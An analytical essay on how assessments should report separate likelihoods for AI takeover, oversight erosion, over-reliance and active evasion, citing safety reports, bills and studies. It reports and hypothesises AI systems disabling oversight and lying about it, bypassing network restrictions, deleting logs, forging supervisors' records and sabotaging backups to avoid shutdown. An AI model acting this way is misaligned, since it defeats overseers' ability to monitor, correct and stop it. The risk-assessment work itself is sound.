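# Reporting separate likelihoods for different kinds of loss of control over AI

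## What loss of control means and what assessments now report

In AI safety research and policy, loss of control over AI means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised this concern in the early decades of computing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both oblige developers to assess and mitigate the risk. Scientific bodies that advise governments on AI also cover it.

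A government that reads these assessments will want to know how likely loss of control is. Nobody can give a number without knowing which event it refers to, and at present that is often unclear. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the *Playbook*, complains that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term, and proposes a severity scale as a remedy. Another remedy is to give each meaning its own likelihood, though this is difficult because one course of events can fit several meanings at once.

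### Four notions

Most uses of the term "loss of control" fall under four notions. In a takeover, AI systems hold decisive power over a society or the world, and people cannot take it back. For example, a group of AI agents might run a country's armed forces, banks and electricity grid and ignore every order to hand them over, while nobody is strong enough to force them. In oversight erosion, people still supervise AI systems in name but can no longer check, correct or stop them in practice, as when engineers approve thousands of AI-written code changes a day that none of them has time to read. In over-reliance, people or institutions depend on AI so heavily that they cannot overrule it or do without it. For example, a tax authority that has dismissed its human assessors must accept whatever its AI system calculates. In active evasion, an AI system acts to avoid or defeat monitoring, restriction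 or shutdown, for instance by deleting the log of its actions before its operator can read it.

Takeover is an end state that a society has either reached or not. Oversight erosion is a gradual process that people may halt or reverse, so anyone estimating its probability has to specify how far it must go before it counts. Over-reliance is a condition that can exist in one hospital but not another.

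Active evasion is a behaviour that may occur once or ten thousand times, and it has already occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Outside the laboratory, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions in the 2026 incident that ended in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a United Nations brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A likelihood of active evasion is therefore informative only if it specifies a scale or a consequence, such as evasion that goes unnoticed for a month or that the operator cannot end.

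The notions also differ in what the AI system has to do. Evasion requires a system that works against its operators, but over-reliance can arise when people come to depend completely on a system that does exactly what they ask. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that humans can lose control even if no AI system gains it, because disruption alone may leave people unable to get what they want. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A firm can lose control of one product but keep control of the business, and one group may have lost control of a situation that another still controls.

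Their survey of the literature found that discussion of loss of control is broadly about takeover by capable AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. But some authors define it as a failure of human oversight, and others as AI systems actively undermining human control. Still others describe a gradual loss, in which the economy, culture and the state drift away from human preferences. Company policies vary too. Meta's focuses on the company's own inability to understand and oversee its models, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

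*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) already divides loss of control into erosion of control, unleashed AI agents and "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop ever better AI systems. These categories are partly based on cause, since recursion is a way people might lose control and could lead to either takeover or erosion of oversight.

### The International AI Safety Report

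The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Those governments wanted to understand AI risks well enough for institutions to act in proportion to the risks' severity and likelihood. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. The second edition appeared in February 2026.

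Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The condition about regaining control excludes ordinary misbehaviour, which they cover in a separate section on reliability, and failures that engineers can fix quickly. The definition is still wider than takeover. An AI system that had copied itself onto servers around the world, and that nobody could remove, would meet it even if the system held no power over any society.

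A footnote narrows the section's scope further to active loss of control, in which AI systems use their capabilities to undermine oversight. This excludes passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people over-rely on it for decisions or other important functions of society. The footnote points to a later section on human autonomy, which partly discusses similar scenarios. In the classification of risks, active loss of control comes under malfunctions and human autonomy under systemic risks.

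The four notions do not divide neatly into active and passive. Takeover, one of the most severe outcomes, is active if AI systems bring it about by defeating their overseers. Active evasion is also on the active side, but it is treated as a capability that makes loss of control possible, not as loss of control itself. Over-reliance is passive. Oversight erosion can be either, since oversight may weaken because an AI system hides what it does or because supervisors have stopped looking.

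Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present together for active loss of control: AI systems with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the access and opportunity. A likelihood estimate based on those factors leaves out passive loss of control, because people can over-rely on AI systems that have no harmful propensity.

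The section on autonomy does not fill the gap, because much of its evidence concerns individuals. One clinical study found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Such findings make it plausible that dependence can grow, but they do not establish how likely it is that a ministry or a banking system will one day be unable to overrule its software.

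Bengio and colleagues give no number for the likelihood of active loss of control either. They write that expert opinion on it varies greatly. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider them likely enough to merit attention, given how severe they could be. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. They also list the lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation among the gaps in the evidence.

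That is a reasonable basis for withholding a figure. The same volume presents more specific forecasts on other matters, drawing on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, so this is not an objection to forecasting in general. Some of the disagreement among experts may also come from the wording of the question. An expert who takes "loss of control" to mean takeover will give a different answer from one who takes it to mean AI agents evading their monitoring, even if both expect the same events.

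### The EU Code and the UN Panel

The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The loss does not have to be permanent or hard to undo to meet this definition.

Suppose an AI agent ignores its operator's stop commands for two days, until technicians cut the power. This falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It may well count under the Code, because for two days the operator could not reliably shut the model down.

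The Code also comes closer than the scientific assessments to requiring likelihoods. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that loss of control is one of four risks that providers must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive use of AI in cyberspace; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a provider must assess likelihood and severity, decide whether the level is acceptable and, if not, add mitigations and repeat the process. But these judgements concern a single company's model, and the public sees little of them. Companies need publish only summaries, with high-level descriptions of the results, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Code's appendix on types of risk does acknowledge the problem of overlap, describing its broad types, such as risks to public health and risks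 to safety, as "distinct but in some cases overlapping".

The United Nations has its own assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the Panel's brief of 21 September 2026, gives the brief's definition. Control is lost when people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. This is close to the Code's definition, and neither specifies whether people can later recover control.

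Bengio therefore chairs one assessment that defines loss of control as control being nearly impossible to recover, and co-chairs another, the Panel's, that requires only that control has become unreliable. Any scenario that fits the narrower definition also fits the wider one, so experts who answered consistently would give the Panel's version at least as high a likelihood as the other. A reader comparing the two figures could easily mistake this difference in definition for a change in the evidence.

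There are no such figures to compare. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control in its brief. It does not predict that outcome, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief does report a strong finding, which Bengio describes in terms much like the three factors of the February report: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all occurred together in a real system. In February he and his colleagues had still judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. Readers cannot tell from either document whether the likelihood has risen, or by how much.

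The Panel published its first general assessment between the two, on 1 July 2026. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, but attaches no likelihood to the warning. The Panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

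### Separate, joint and conditional probability

If an assessment did give likelihoods for several notions, its readers would need to know which kind of probability each figure was. For example, suppose someone has fixed exactly what counts as oversight erosion (A) and active evasion (B), and by what date. The table shows how 100 equally likely futures might then divide, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

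| | Active evasion occurs | Active evasion does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight erosion occurs | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Oversight erosion does not occur | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The separate likelihood of one kind of loss of control, which statisticians call its marginal probability, is the probability that it occurs, whether or not the other kind does. Here P(A) = 0.30 and P(B) = 0.20. The joint probability is the probability that both occur, here P(A and B) = 0.12.

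The conditional probability of one notion given another is their joint probability divided by the separate likelihood of the notion taken as given. Oversight erosion occurs in 30 futures, and 12 of those also contain active evasion, so the probability of evasion given erosion is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. The probability of erosion given evasion is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. People often confuse these two probabilities.

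If the two kinds of loss of control were independent, the probability of both would be 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. In the example it is 0.12, twice as high. Such a link would be unsurprising, because AI systems that nobody effectively supervises have more opportunities to evade the remaining controls.

The likelihood of at least one of the two follows from a simple rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

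With the numbers above, that is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.38. Simple addition would have given 0.50, because it counts the 12 futures that contain both notions once under oversight erosion and again under active evasion. Correcting for this requires subtracting the joint probability, which can't be worked out from the two separate likelihoods alone.

Overlap between kinds of loss of control is hard to avoid. In one hypothetical case, an electricity company has AI agents run its grid and lays off most of its dispatchers, until it can no longer manage without the agents. The few remaining supervisors approve decisions they cannot follow. One agent disables the monitoring software to escape a limit on its permissions. Years later, similar agents run so much of the country's infrastructure, and defend their control of it so well, that no government can remove them. This scenario includes over-reliance,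 oversight erosion, active evasion and takeover. An assessment with a separate likelihood for each would be right to include the scenario in all four, but a reader who added the likelihoods together would count it four times. Classifying it only as takeover would prevent the double counting, but would make the other three kinds look less likely than they are.

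## Deciding whether to give separate likelihoods

Giving each notion its own likelihood takes more work than giving one figure for all of them. Assessors have to define four events, explain how they overlap and obtain a number or a range for each. A bill before the US Senate shows what can go wrong if assessors skip this work.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test the most advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" for a given system. These incidents include loss-of-control scenarios.

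Hawley and Blumenthal define such a scenario by listing seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. The AI system might behave contrary to its instructions, deviate from its operators' rules, alter safety constraints without authorisation, operate beyond its intended scope, pursue goals that its designers did not intend, subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms, or otherwise behave unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. A customer service chatbot that offers a refund against its operator's instructions arguably meets the definition.

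The probability that at least one of several kinds of loss of control occurs cannot be lower than the probability of the most likely kind. Since AI systems often fail to follow instructions, the department could correctly report a combined likelihood close to 100% for almost every system it tested. Congress would learn nothing from that figure about whether any of the systems might disable its own shutdown mechanism.

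The definition also omits over-reliance, which requires no misbehaviour by the AI system. It covers oversight erosion if an AI system subverts the oversight, but not if the supervisors stop paying attention. It does not list takeover separately, although another clause requires the programme to help Congress determine whether AI systems could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. The bill lists "scheming behavior" as a further kind of adverse incident, which includes deceiving operators by trying to subvert oversight. An AI agent that tricked its operator and disabled its monitoring would therefore come under both headings and could be counted twice.

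Under the bill, the department could report a likelihood for each of the seven behaviours, which would solve much of the problem. But the bill may never take effect. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. Almost a year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The Speaker had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Senators also left for the recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

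Democrats then won majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was still unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI would take. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce theirs unless it passes by early January 2027.

Other American proposals create a demand for likelihoods less directly. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could hardly make that finding without some view of how likely the catastrophe was. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which MeriTalk covered, would have developers report incidents in which they lose control over autonomous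 agents. Counts of such incidents would help experts estimate how likely active evasion is, but would be of little help in estimating over-reliance.

### Different evidence

The main scientific argument for giving separate likelihoods is that the evidence differs for each kind of loss of control. Most of the evidence on active evasion comes from tests of AI models and from incidents, while the evidence on over-reliance comes from studies of how people and institutions use AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) discusses the two kinds of evidence in different sections. The Consensus is a research agenda from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

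Casper and Mindermann define loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. Their definition covers passive as well as active loss of control, unlike the corresponding section of the *International AI Safety Report*. Assessing the risk depends partly on forecasting capabilities such as evading oversight, seizing money or computing power and carrying out cyberattacks. It also depends on propensities, meaning how often and why AI systems use those capabilities. Researchers have begun to measure some components, such as whether an AI agent copies itself or resists shutdown. Casper and Mindermann treat the results as early evidence about those components, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. They call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical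 science".

Tests of models provide little evidence about some of the other routes to loss of control, such as people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, or AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. The section on loss of control gives no likelihood for any route.

The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research did not consider its test results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. Anyone estimating the likelihood of active evasion has to allow for this. Researchers who study how people use AI avoid the problem, but the effects they look for are diffuse and slow. One analysis of posts in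 a Reddit forum about ChatGPT found sharp increases in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Like much of the evidence on over-reliance, those posts concern individuals rather than institutions.

Evidence about one kind of loss of control may not apply to another. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that threat models link to loss of control. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment. They rate loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", but this grade does not apply to over-reliance because they leave out passive loss of control.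 The grades also differ between properties. Strategic deception is weakly plausible, autonomous replication is speculative because the two available studies conflict, and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) is weakly implausible.

Separate likelihoods matter most when an assessment comes out every year. A better shutdown test should change the estimate for active evasion, and a survey of government departments should change the estimate for over-reliance. If the only published figure is an overall likelihood, and it rises from 15% to 20% between editions, readers cannot tell which kind of finding raised it.

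However, the evidence does not divide neatly among the four notions. Nobody has observed a takeover, so any estimate of its likelihood has to draw on evidence about the other three. Oversight erosion requires evidence about both AI systems and people. Casper and Mindermann note that AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that human operators may struggle to verify such oversight. To find out how far oversight has eroded, researchers would have to test the models and also observe the staff at work.

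### Different remedies

Different kinds of loss of control also call for different remedies. According to Crowell & Moring, Congressman Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. A kill switch is useful against an AI agent that evades its operator, if the agent cannot disable the switch. It helps much less with over-reliance, because officials will not dare to switch off an AI system that their country's hospitals and power stations cannot run without. That country needs trained staff, manual backups and regular practice in working without AI.

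Reducing one kind of loss of control can make another more likely. For example, a company that uses AI systems to monitor its AI agents may catch more evasion, but its engineers may also come to understand less of what the monitors do. Active evasion would become less likely and oversight erosion more likely. A single total likelihood might hardly change, so a reader could conclude that neither risk had changed.

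A government also needs separate likelihoods to weigh how likely each kind of loss of control is against how severe it would be. A 5% chance of takeover may deserve more money than a 40% chance of oversight erosion, because takeover would be so much worse.

### Disagreement about words

Suppose an interviewer asks two experts how likely loss of control is by 2040. One answers 5% and the other 40%, so they seem to disagree deeply about the future of AI. The interviewer then explains exactly what would count as each of the four notions and asks again.

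| Question | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Loss of control" | 5% | 40% |
| Takeover | 5% | 5% |
| Active evasion that the operator cannot end | 15% | 15% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 30% |
| Oversight erosion | 40% | 40% |

The two experts expect the same things, but the first took "loss of control" to mean takeover and the second took it to mean oversight erosion. Averaging their first answers would have given 22.5%, a likelihood that neither expert would assign to any of the four kinds of loss of control.

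The same confusion can make experts appear to agree when they don't. Two other experts might both answer 20%, the first meaning takeover and the second meaning over-reliance. If the second puts takeover at 1%, their estimates for takeover differ by a factor of twenty, and anyone who reported a consensus would miss that.

A clear definition can also prevent this confusion. If an assessment defined loss of control as takeover and asked about nothing else, both experts in the table would answer 5%. But its readers would not find out about oversight erosion, which both experts consider eight times as likely. If the assessment instead defined loss of control as any of the four, the likelihood would include erosion, but readers would not know which notion the experts had in mind. The risk of confusion is therefore always a reason to define terms clearly, but it is a reason to give separate likelihoods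 only where readers need to know about more than one notion.

In September 2026, for example, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that hacking by swarms of rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger, while President Trump, in the same week, called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, as Solender reported. The senators were talking about something close to active evasion, and the president about takeover. Someone can believe both that AI agents have escaped their operators' restrictions and that they will never take over the world. A single likelihood for "loss of control" would not have shown where the two sides disagreed.

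### Objections to splitting

The evidence may be too weak to support even one likelihood, let alone four. Casper and Mindermann describe the field as mainly predictive, which fits this objection. The findings of Uuk and colleagues fit it too. They stress that their grades are not probabilities, and none of their 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the experiment. For the most dangerous properties, it may be impossible to run a sufficiently realistic test responsibly.

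Experts don't have to give an exact number for each kind of loss of control. They can give an interval, such as 5% to 40%, or abstain on one question and answer another, as some experts did in a climate study. They can also rank the kinds, since someone who would never give a number for takeover may still be sure that it is less likely than over-reliance. A single total leaves less room for this, because an expert who has no idea how likely takeover is must either guess or refuse the whole question.

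These alternatives also have limits. An interval from 1% to 60% rules out very little, and a ranking does not show whether even the most likely notion is likely. Readers can also misunderstand verbal grades, and Uuk and colleagues have to explain that "weakly plausible" does not mean that the risk is unlikely. Authors who avoid numbers often end up giving likelihoods anyway. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the risk quantitatively, but argue that a society whose AI systems have enough access, permissions and capabilities is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Readers will attach different numbers to "highly unlikely".

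Giving several figures can also suggest more precision than the experts have. If a report gives 15% for one notion and 18% for another, readers will assume that the experts could tell them apart. The assessors can avoid this by rounding the figures or merging the two lines. A single figure from the same experts would be no more reliable, since they would still have to think about all four notions and combine them in their heads, where nobody could check the result. Splitting a question can also distort the answers, but that is a matter for survey design.

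Some readers will add the separate likelihoods to get an overall one. The four in the table add up to 90%, which is too high because the kinds of loss of control overlap. Assessors can prevent this mistake by also printing the likelihood that at least one kind occurs. This requires asking experts about overlaps, which is harder than asking about each kind separately. If assessors print only a warning not to add the figures, many readers will add them anyway.

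Negotiation may be a more serious problem for bodies that work by consensus. The members of a body such as the UN Panel would have to agree on a threshold, a date and a range for each notion, and some might accept a higher figure for one notion in exchange for a lower figure for another. A single vague statement is easier to agree on because each member can interpret it differently, but they would then agree only on the wording. Such a body could save time by commissioning an expert survey and publishing the answers without endorsing each one. The problem hardly applies to a government department or a research group, which doesn't need dozens of people to agree.

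Finally, people will quote selectively, and separate figures make this easier. Critics of the AI industry can cite the 40% and those who want to calm the public can cite the 5%, and both will be quoting accurately. But if a report gives a single figure of 40% for loss of control, anyone can present that as the likelihood of takeover and no reader can check. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise the alarm over minor events and so make the public sceptical of real warnings. Labelling every number reduces that danger, at least among people who read past the headline.

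### Five ways to report

Assessors can publish no likelihood, give one for loss of control as a whole, give separate ones for active and passive loss of control, or give one for each of the four notions. They can also give likelihoods that apply only under a stated scenario, such as a particular level of AI use in public services. The table compares these options by what a reader can do with each.

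| Option | What readers can do | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| No likelihood | Study the evidence and make their own estimate | Compare the risk with others, or check the assessors' judgement later |
| One total | Compare loss of control as a whole with other risks, if the definition is clear | Choose between remedies, or see which notion has become more likely |
| Active against passive | Divide effort between safer AI systems and less dependent institutions | Tell takeover from lesser forms of active loss of control |
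| All four notions | Match each likelihood to a remedy and a severity, and check each later | Work out the likelihood of at least one without knowing the overlaps |
| Likelihoods under stated scenarios | Compare policies that lead to different scenarios | Find the overall likelihood without knowing how likely each scenario is |

An energy ministry might have to choose between paying for better tests of AI agents and paying for dispatchers who can run the electricity grid by hand. If the assessment gives no likelihood, the ministry has to make its own estimate, probably with less expertise than the assessors had. A combined likelihood of 40% for all kinds of loss of control might lead it to spend more, but would not help it choose between the two.

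The division into active and passive nearly meets this ministry's needs, because the tests address active loss of control and the dispatchers address passive. It also requires only two figures, and both the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus already use the distinction. But assessors would have to split oversight erosion by cause, which is difficult because in many real cases an AI system hides what it does while its supervisors are not looking very hard. Both kinds of loss can also occur in the same future, so readers could not safely add even these two figures.

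If the four likelihoods matched the figures of the two experts above, the ministry could see that over-reliance is twice as likely as active evasion. To estimate how much the dispatchers would help, it would also need likelihoods under stated scenarios. For example, experts might judge that, if AI agents run most of the grid by 2035, over-reliance has a likelihood of 60% without trained dispatchers and 10% with them. The ministry could then compare that difference with the dispatchers' salaries.

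Scenarios also remove some of the reasons experts disagree. If a scenario specifies what AI systems can do and how people deploy them, experts will differ mainly about how the systems will behave. But the assessors have to choose the scenarios, and a report that includes only frightening ones will give alarmingly high likelihoods. Adding scenarios also multiplies the number of likelihoods a consensus body would have to negotiate. Four notions of loss of control under two scenarios require eight likelihoods.

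### When to split

Assessors can compare kinds of loss of control two at a time. A pair deserves separate likelihoods if the estimates rest on different evidence, if a measure that made one kind less likely would barely change the likelihood of the other, or if experts clearly rank one as more likely. If none of these holds, a second figure adds little and assessors can merge the two.

Active evasion and over-reliance clearly warrant separate likelihoods, because they differ in both the evidence for each estimate and the remedies that apply. Takeover and active evasion are more alike, because tests of AI models inform both estimates and many of the same safeguards apply. They still warrant separate likelihoods because few experts would rank them as equally likely, given that AI agents have already evaded restrictions but no AI system has taken over a society.

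Oversight erosion and over-reliance are the hardest pair to separate. Studies of people at work are relevant to both, and it is not obvious which one experts would rank higher. However, their remedies sometimes differ. A tax authority that hires auditors who can follow its AI system's calculations restores oversight, but it still cannot assess millions of tax returns without the system. An assessment should report the two separately if officials will use it to choose between hiring auditors and keeping human assessors, but it could merge them if it only compares AI with other national risks.

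Assessors can also begin by asking experts to rank the notions by likelihood, which takes little effort, before asking for any probabilities. The rankings will indicate which lines the assessors could merge. If the experts disagree about the order, the assessors should keep the lines separate, since a merged figure would hide the disagreement. Ranking works only if every expert uses the same definition of each notion, including how far oversight must erode, or how long an AI system must evade control, before it counts.

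## Defining the categories so that their overlaps are known

Experts can give oversight erosion a probability only if people will later be able to agree on whether it happened. When the wording is vague, people cannot agree even about the present. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to detect loss of control from public information, states that nobody had confirmed a real-world incident as of June. But it also reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of real-world incidents. Both statements can be true because the Observatory collects publicly shared conversations in which an AI system schemes, deceives or otherwise behaves worryingly, which can happen while the operator is still in control. Someone forecasting the number of incidents for 2026 could therefore have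 defended either zero or several hundred.

### From notions to events

To turn a notion of loss of control into an event that either happens or does not, assessors have to specify an actor, a scale, a threshold of harm, a duration and a deadline.

The actor includes whoever loses control as well as the AI system. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as happening when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer their system. That definition would not count a case where a hospital lost control of a diagnostic system that its developer could still steer easily. The definition should also make clear that an AI agent hiding from the police on a criminal's orders does not count as an AI system evading control.

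Scale separates a problem in one hospital from a problem in a national health service. Assessors can set the threshold of harm using a figure that governments already use. Stix and colleagues took theirs from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Many more incidents would meet the lower threshold, so the choice of threshold could change a forecast considerably.

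A minimum duration excludes brief lapses. It also helps because, as Stix and colleagues point out, loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say on which day it occurred. Auditors do not need to know the day if they can show that the condition held throughout a given year.

Without a deadline, even a small annual risk grows towards certainty. A risk of 0.1% a year amounts to about 1.4% over 14 years and 63% over 1,000 years.

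The table gives a draft definition of each notion. The numbers are only starting points for discussion.

| | Takeover | Oversight erosion | Over-reliance | Active evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | One or more AI systems, however they gained power | People whose job is to supervise an AI system | An organisation that runs an essential service with AI | An AI system that nobody told to evade control |
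| Scale | A country of at least 10 million people | An essential service for at least 10 million people | An essential service for at least 10 million people | Any operator, in any country |
| Threshold | The systems have the final say over the armed forces, or over food and energy, and no government can enforce an order against them | In tests, supervisors miss most of the dangerous errors that auditors plant, or cannot stop the system within a day | Overruling the system or working without it for a month would cost at least $1.4 billion | The operator tries to stop the system and fails, and the damage reaches $1.4 billion |
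| Duration | One year | Six months | One year | 30 days |
| Deadline | 31 December 2040 | 31 December 2040 | 31 December 2040 | 31 December 2040 |

The word "takeover" could cover several kinds of disempowerment, so the draft's threshold specifies which ones count. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2024 paper by Bales that distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people. In domination, the systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Under the draft's threshold, domination counts as takeover, and so does disenfranchisement once no government can reverse it. Incapacitation alone does not count, because AI systems could wreck a country's economy without governing anyone.

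The threshold for over-reliance depends on what would happen if an organisation stopped using its AI system. It would be too dangerous to test this by switching off the AI systems in a country's hospitals. Auditors could use a drill in one region or an accidental outage to estimate the effects, but they would sometimes disagree about the result. Oversight erosion is easier to test, since auditors can plant errors without endangering anyone.

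### Power that people hand over

Two stories by the computer scientist Andrew Critch and his co-authors show why a takeover need not include active evasion, even though people might be expected to resist.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, describes a scenario called the "production web". Competing companies adopt software that automates their managers' work, and companies that keep human managers go out of business because they are slower and more expensive. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade mainly with each other, until they can operate without outside input. Auditors learn little because there is no paper trail that a human can read, and board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that the firms are doing harm,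 they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them.

In the story's best ending, people manage to shut the firms down, but doing so causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In a worse ending, they fight the firms or die out before they can organise a defence. Under the draft definitions, over-reliance occurs in every ending. Takeover occurs only if governments cannot enforce an order against the firms for at least a year. An order that governments could enforce, but with ruinous consequences, does not meet that condition.

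*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains a story in which AI systems advise politicians, who all but promise voters that they will follow the advice. The results are good, and some countries later grant AI systems legal rights, including the right to stand for office. Robots eventually outnumber humans among both workers and voters. By the time people protest because solar panels are covering farmland, they have no political or economic power left. Every transfer of power in the story is legal, and none requires an AI system to deceive anyone.

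Bollinger and colleagues describe a more modest version of the same process. Their interviews with experts suggested that, as AI agents prove useful, operators review the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually give up authority they never meant to transfer.

Uuk and colleagues leave out what they call delegated control, in which an AI system acts on its own view of what people would approve of. Anyone estimating takeover can therefore learn little from their evidence on deception and self-replication about how likely people are to hand over power voluntarily.

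### The six pairs

The four notions form six pairs. For each pair, the table shows whether one notion can cause the other and whether one contains the other, with an example of each.

| Pair | Can one cause the other? | Does one contain the other? | A case of both | A case of only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, oversight erosion | Erosion can open the way to takeover | No, because erosion requires supervisors who are still in their jobs | Ministers approve AI decisions unread for years, until the AI systems ignore a refusal | AI systems seize a country within a week and dismiss all supervisors (takeover) |
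| Takeover, over-reliance | Each can cause the other | No, because people can depend on AI systems that still obey | Automated firms supply a country's food and ignore its government | A payment network cannot run without its AI system, which follows every order (over-reliance) |
| Takeover, active evasion | Evasion can lead to takeover | No, because people can hand over power freely | AI agents escape their operator and end up commanding an army | Voters elect AI systems and later cannot vote them out (takeover) |
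| Oversight erosion, over-reliance | Each can cause the other | No, because staff may understand a system that they cannot replace | A pension agency can neither check its AI system's payments nor calculate them itself | Engineers understand every decision of the AI system that runs the grid, but cannot balance the load by hand (over-reliance) |
| Oversight erosion, active evasion | Each can cause the other | No, because supervisors can stop paying attention to an honest system | An AI agent forges the records that its supervisors read | Supervisors no longer read records that are accurate (erosion) |
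| Over-reliance, active evasion | Each can cause the other | No, because people can come to depend on a system that never misbehaves | An AI agent sabotages the manual backup so that nobody dares to shut it down | Governments cannot negotiate treaties without software that hides nothing (over-reliance) |

The treaty software comes from another story by Critch and Russell. A company trains a mediation tool to keep its users engaged. The tool settles small disputes to everyone's satisfaction, but the agreements grow so complex that governments need the tool to manage them. The results are bad for everyone, even though the tool doesn't evade anyone. Critch and Russell also warn that an AI system could learn a form of racketeering, in which it creates new problems for its users so that they need it more. If such a system also disabled its operators' means of doing without it, active evasion would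 cause over-reliance.

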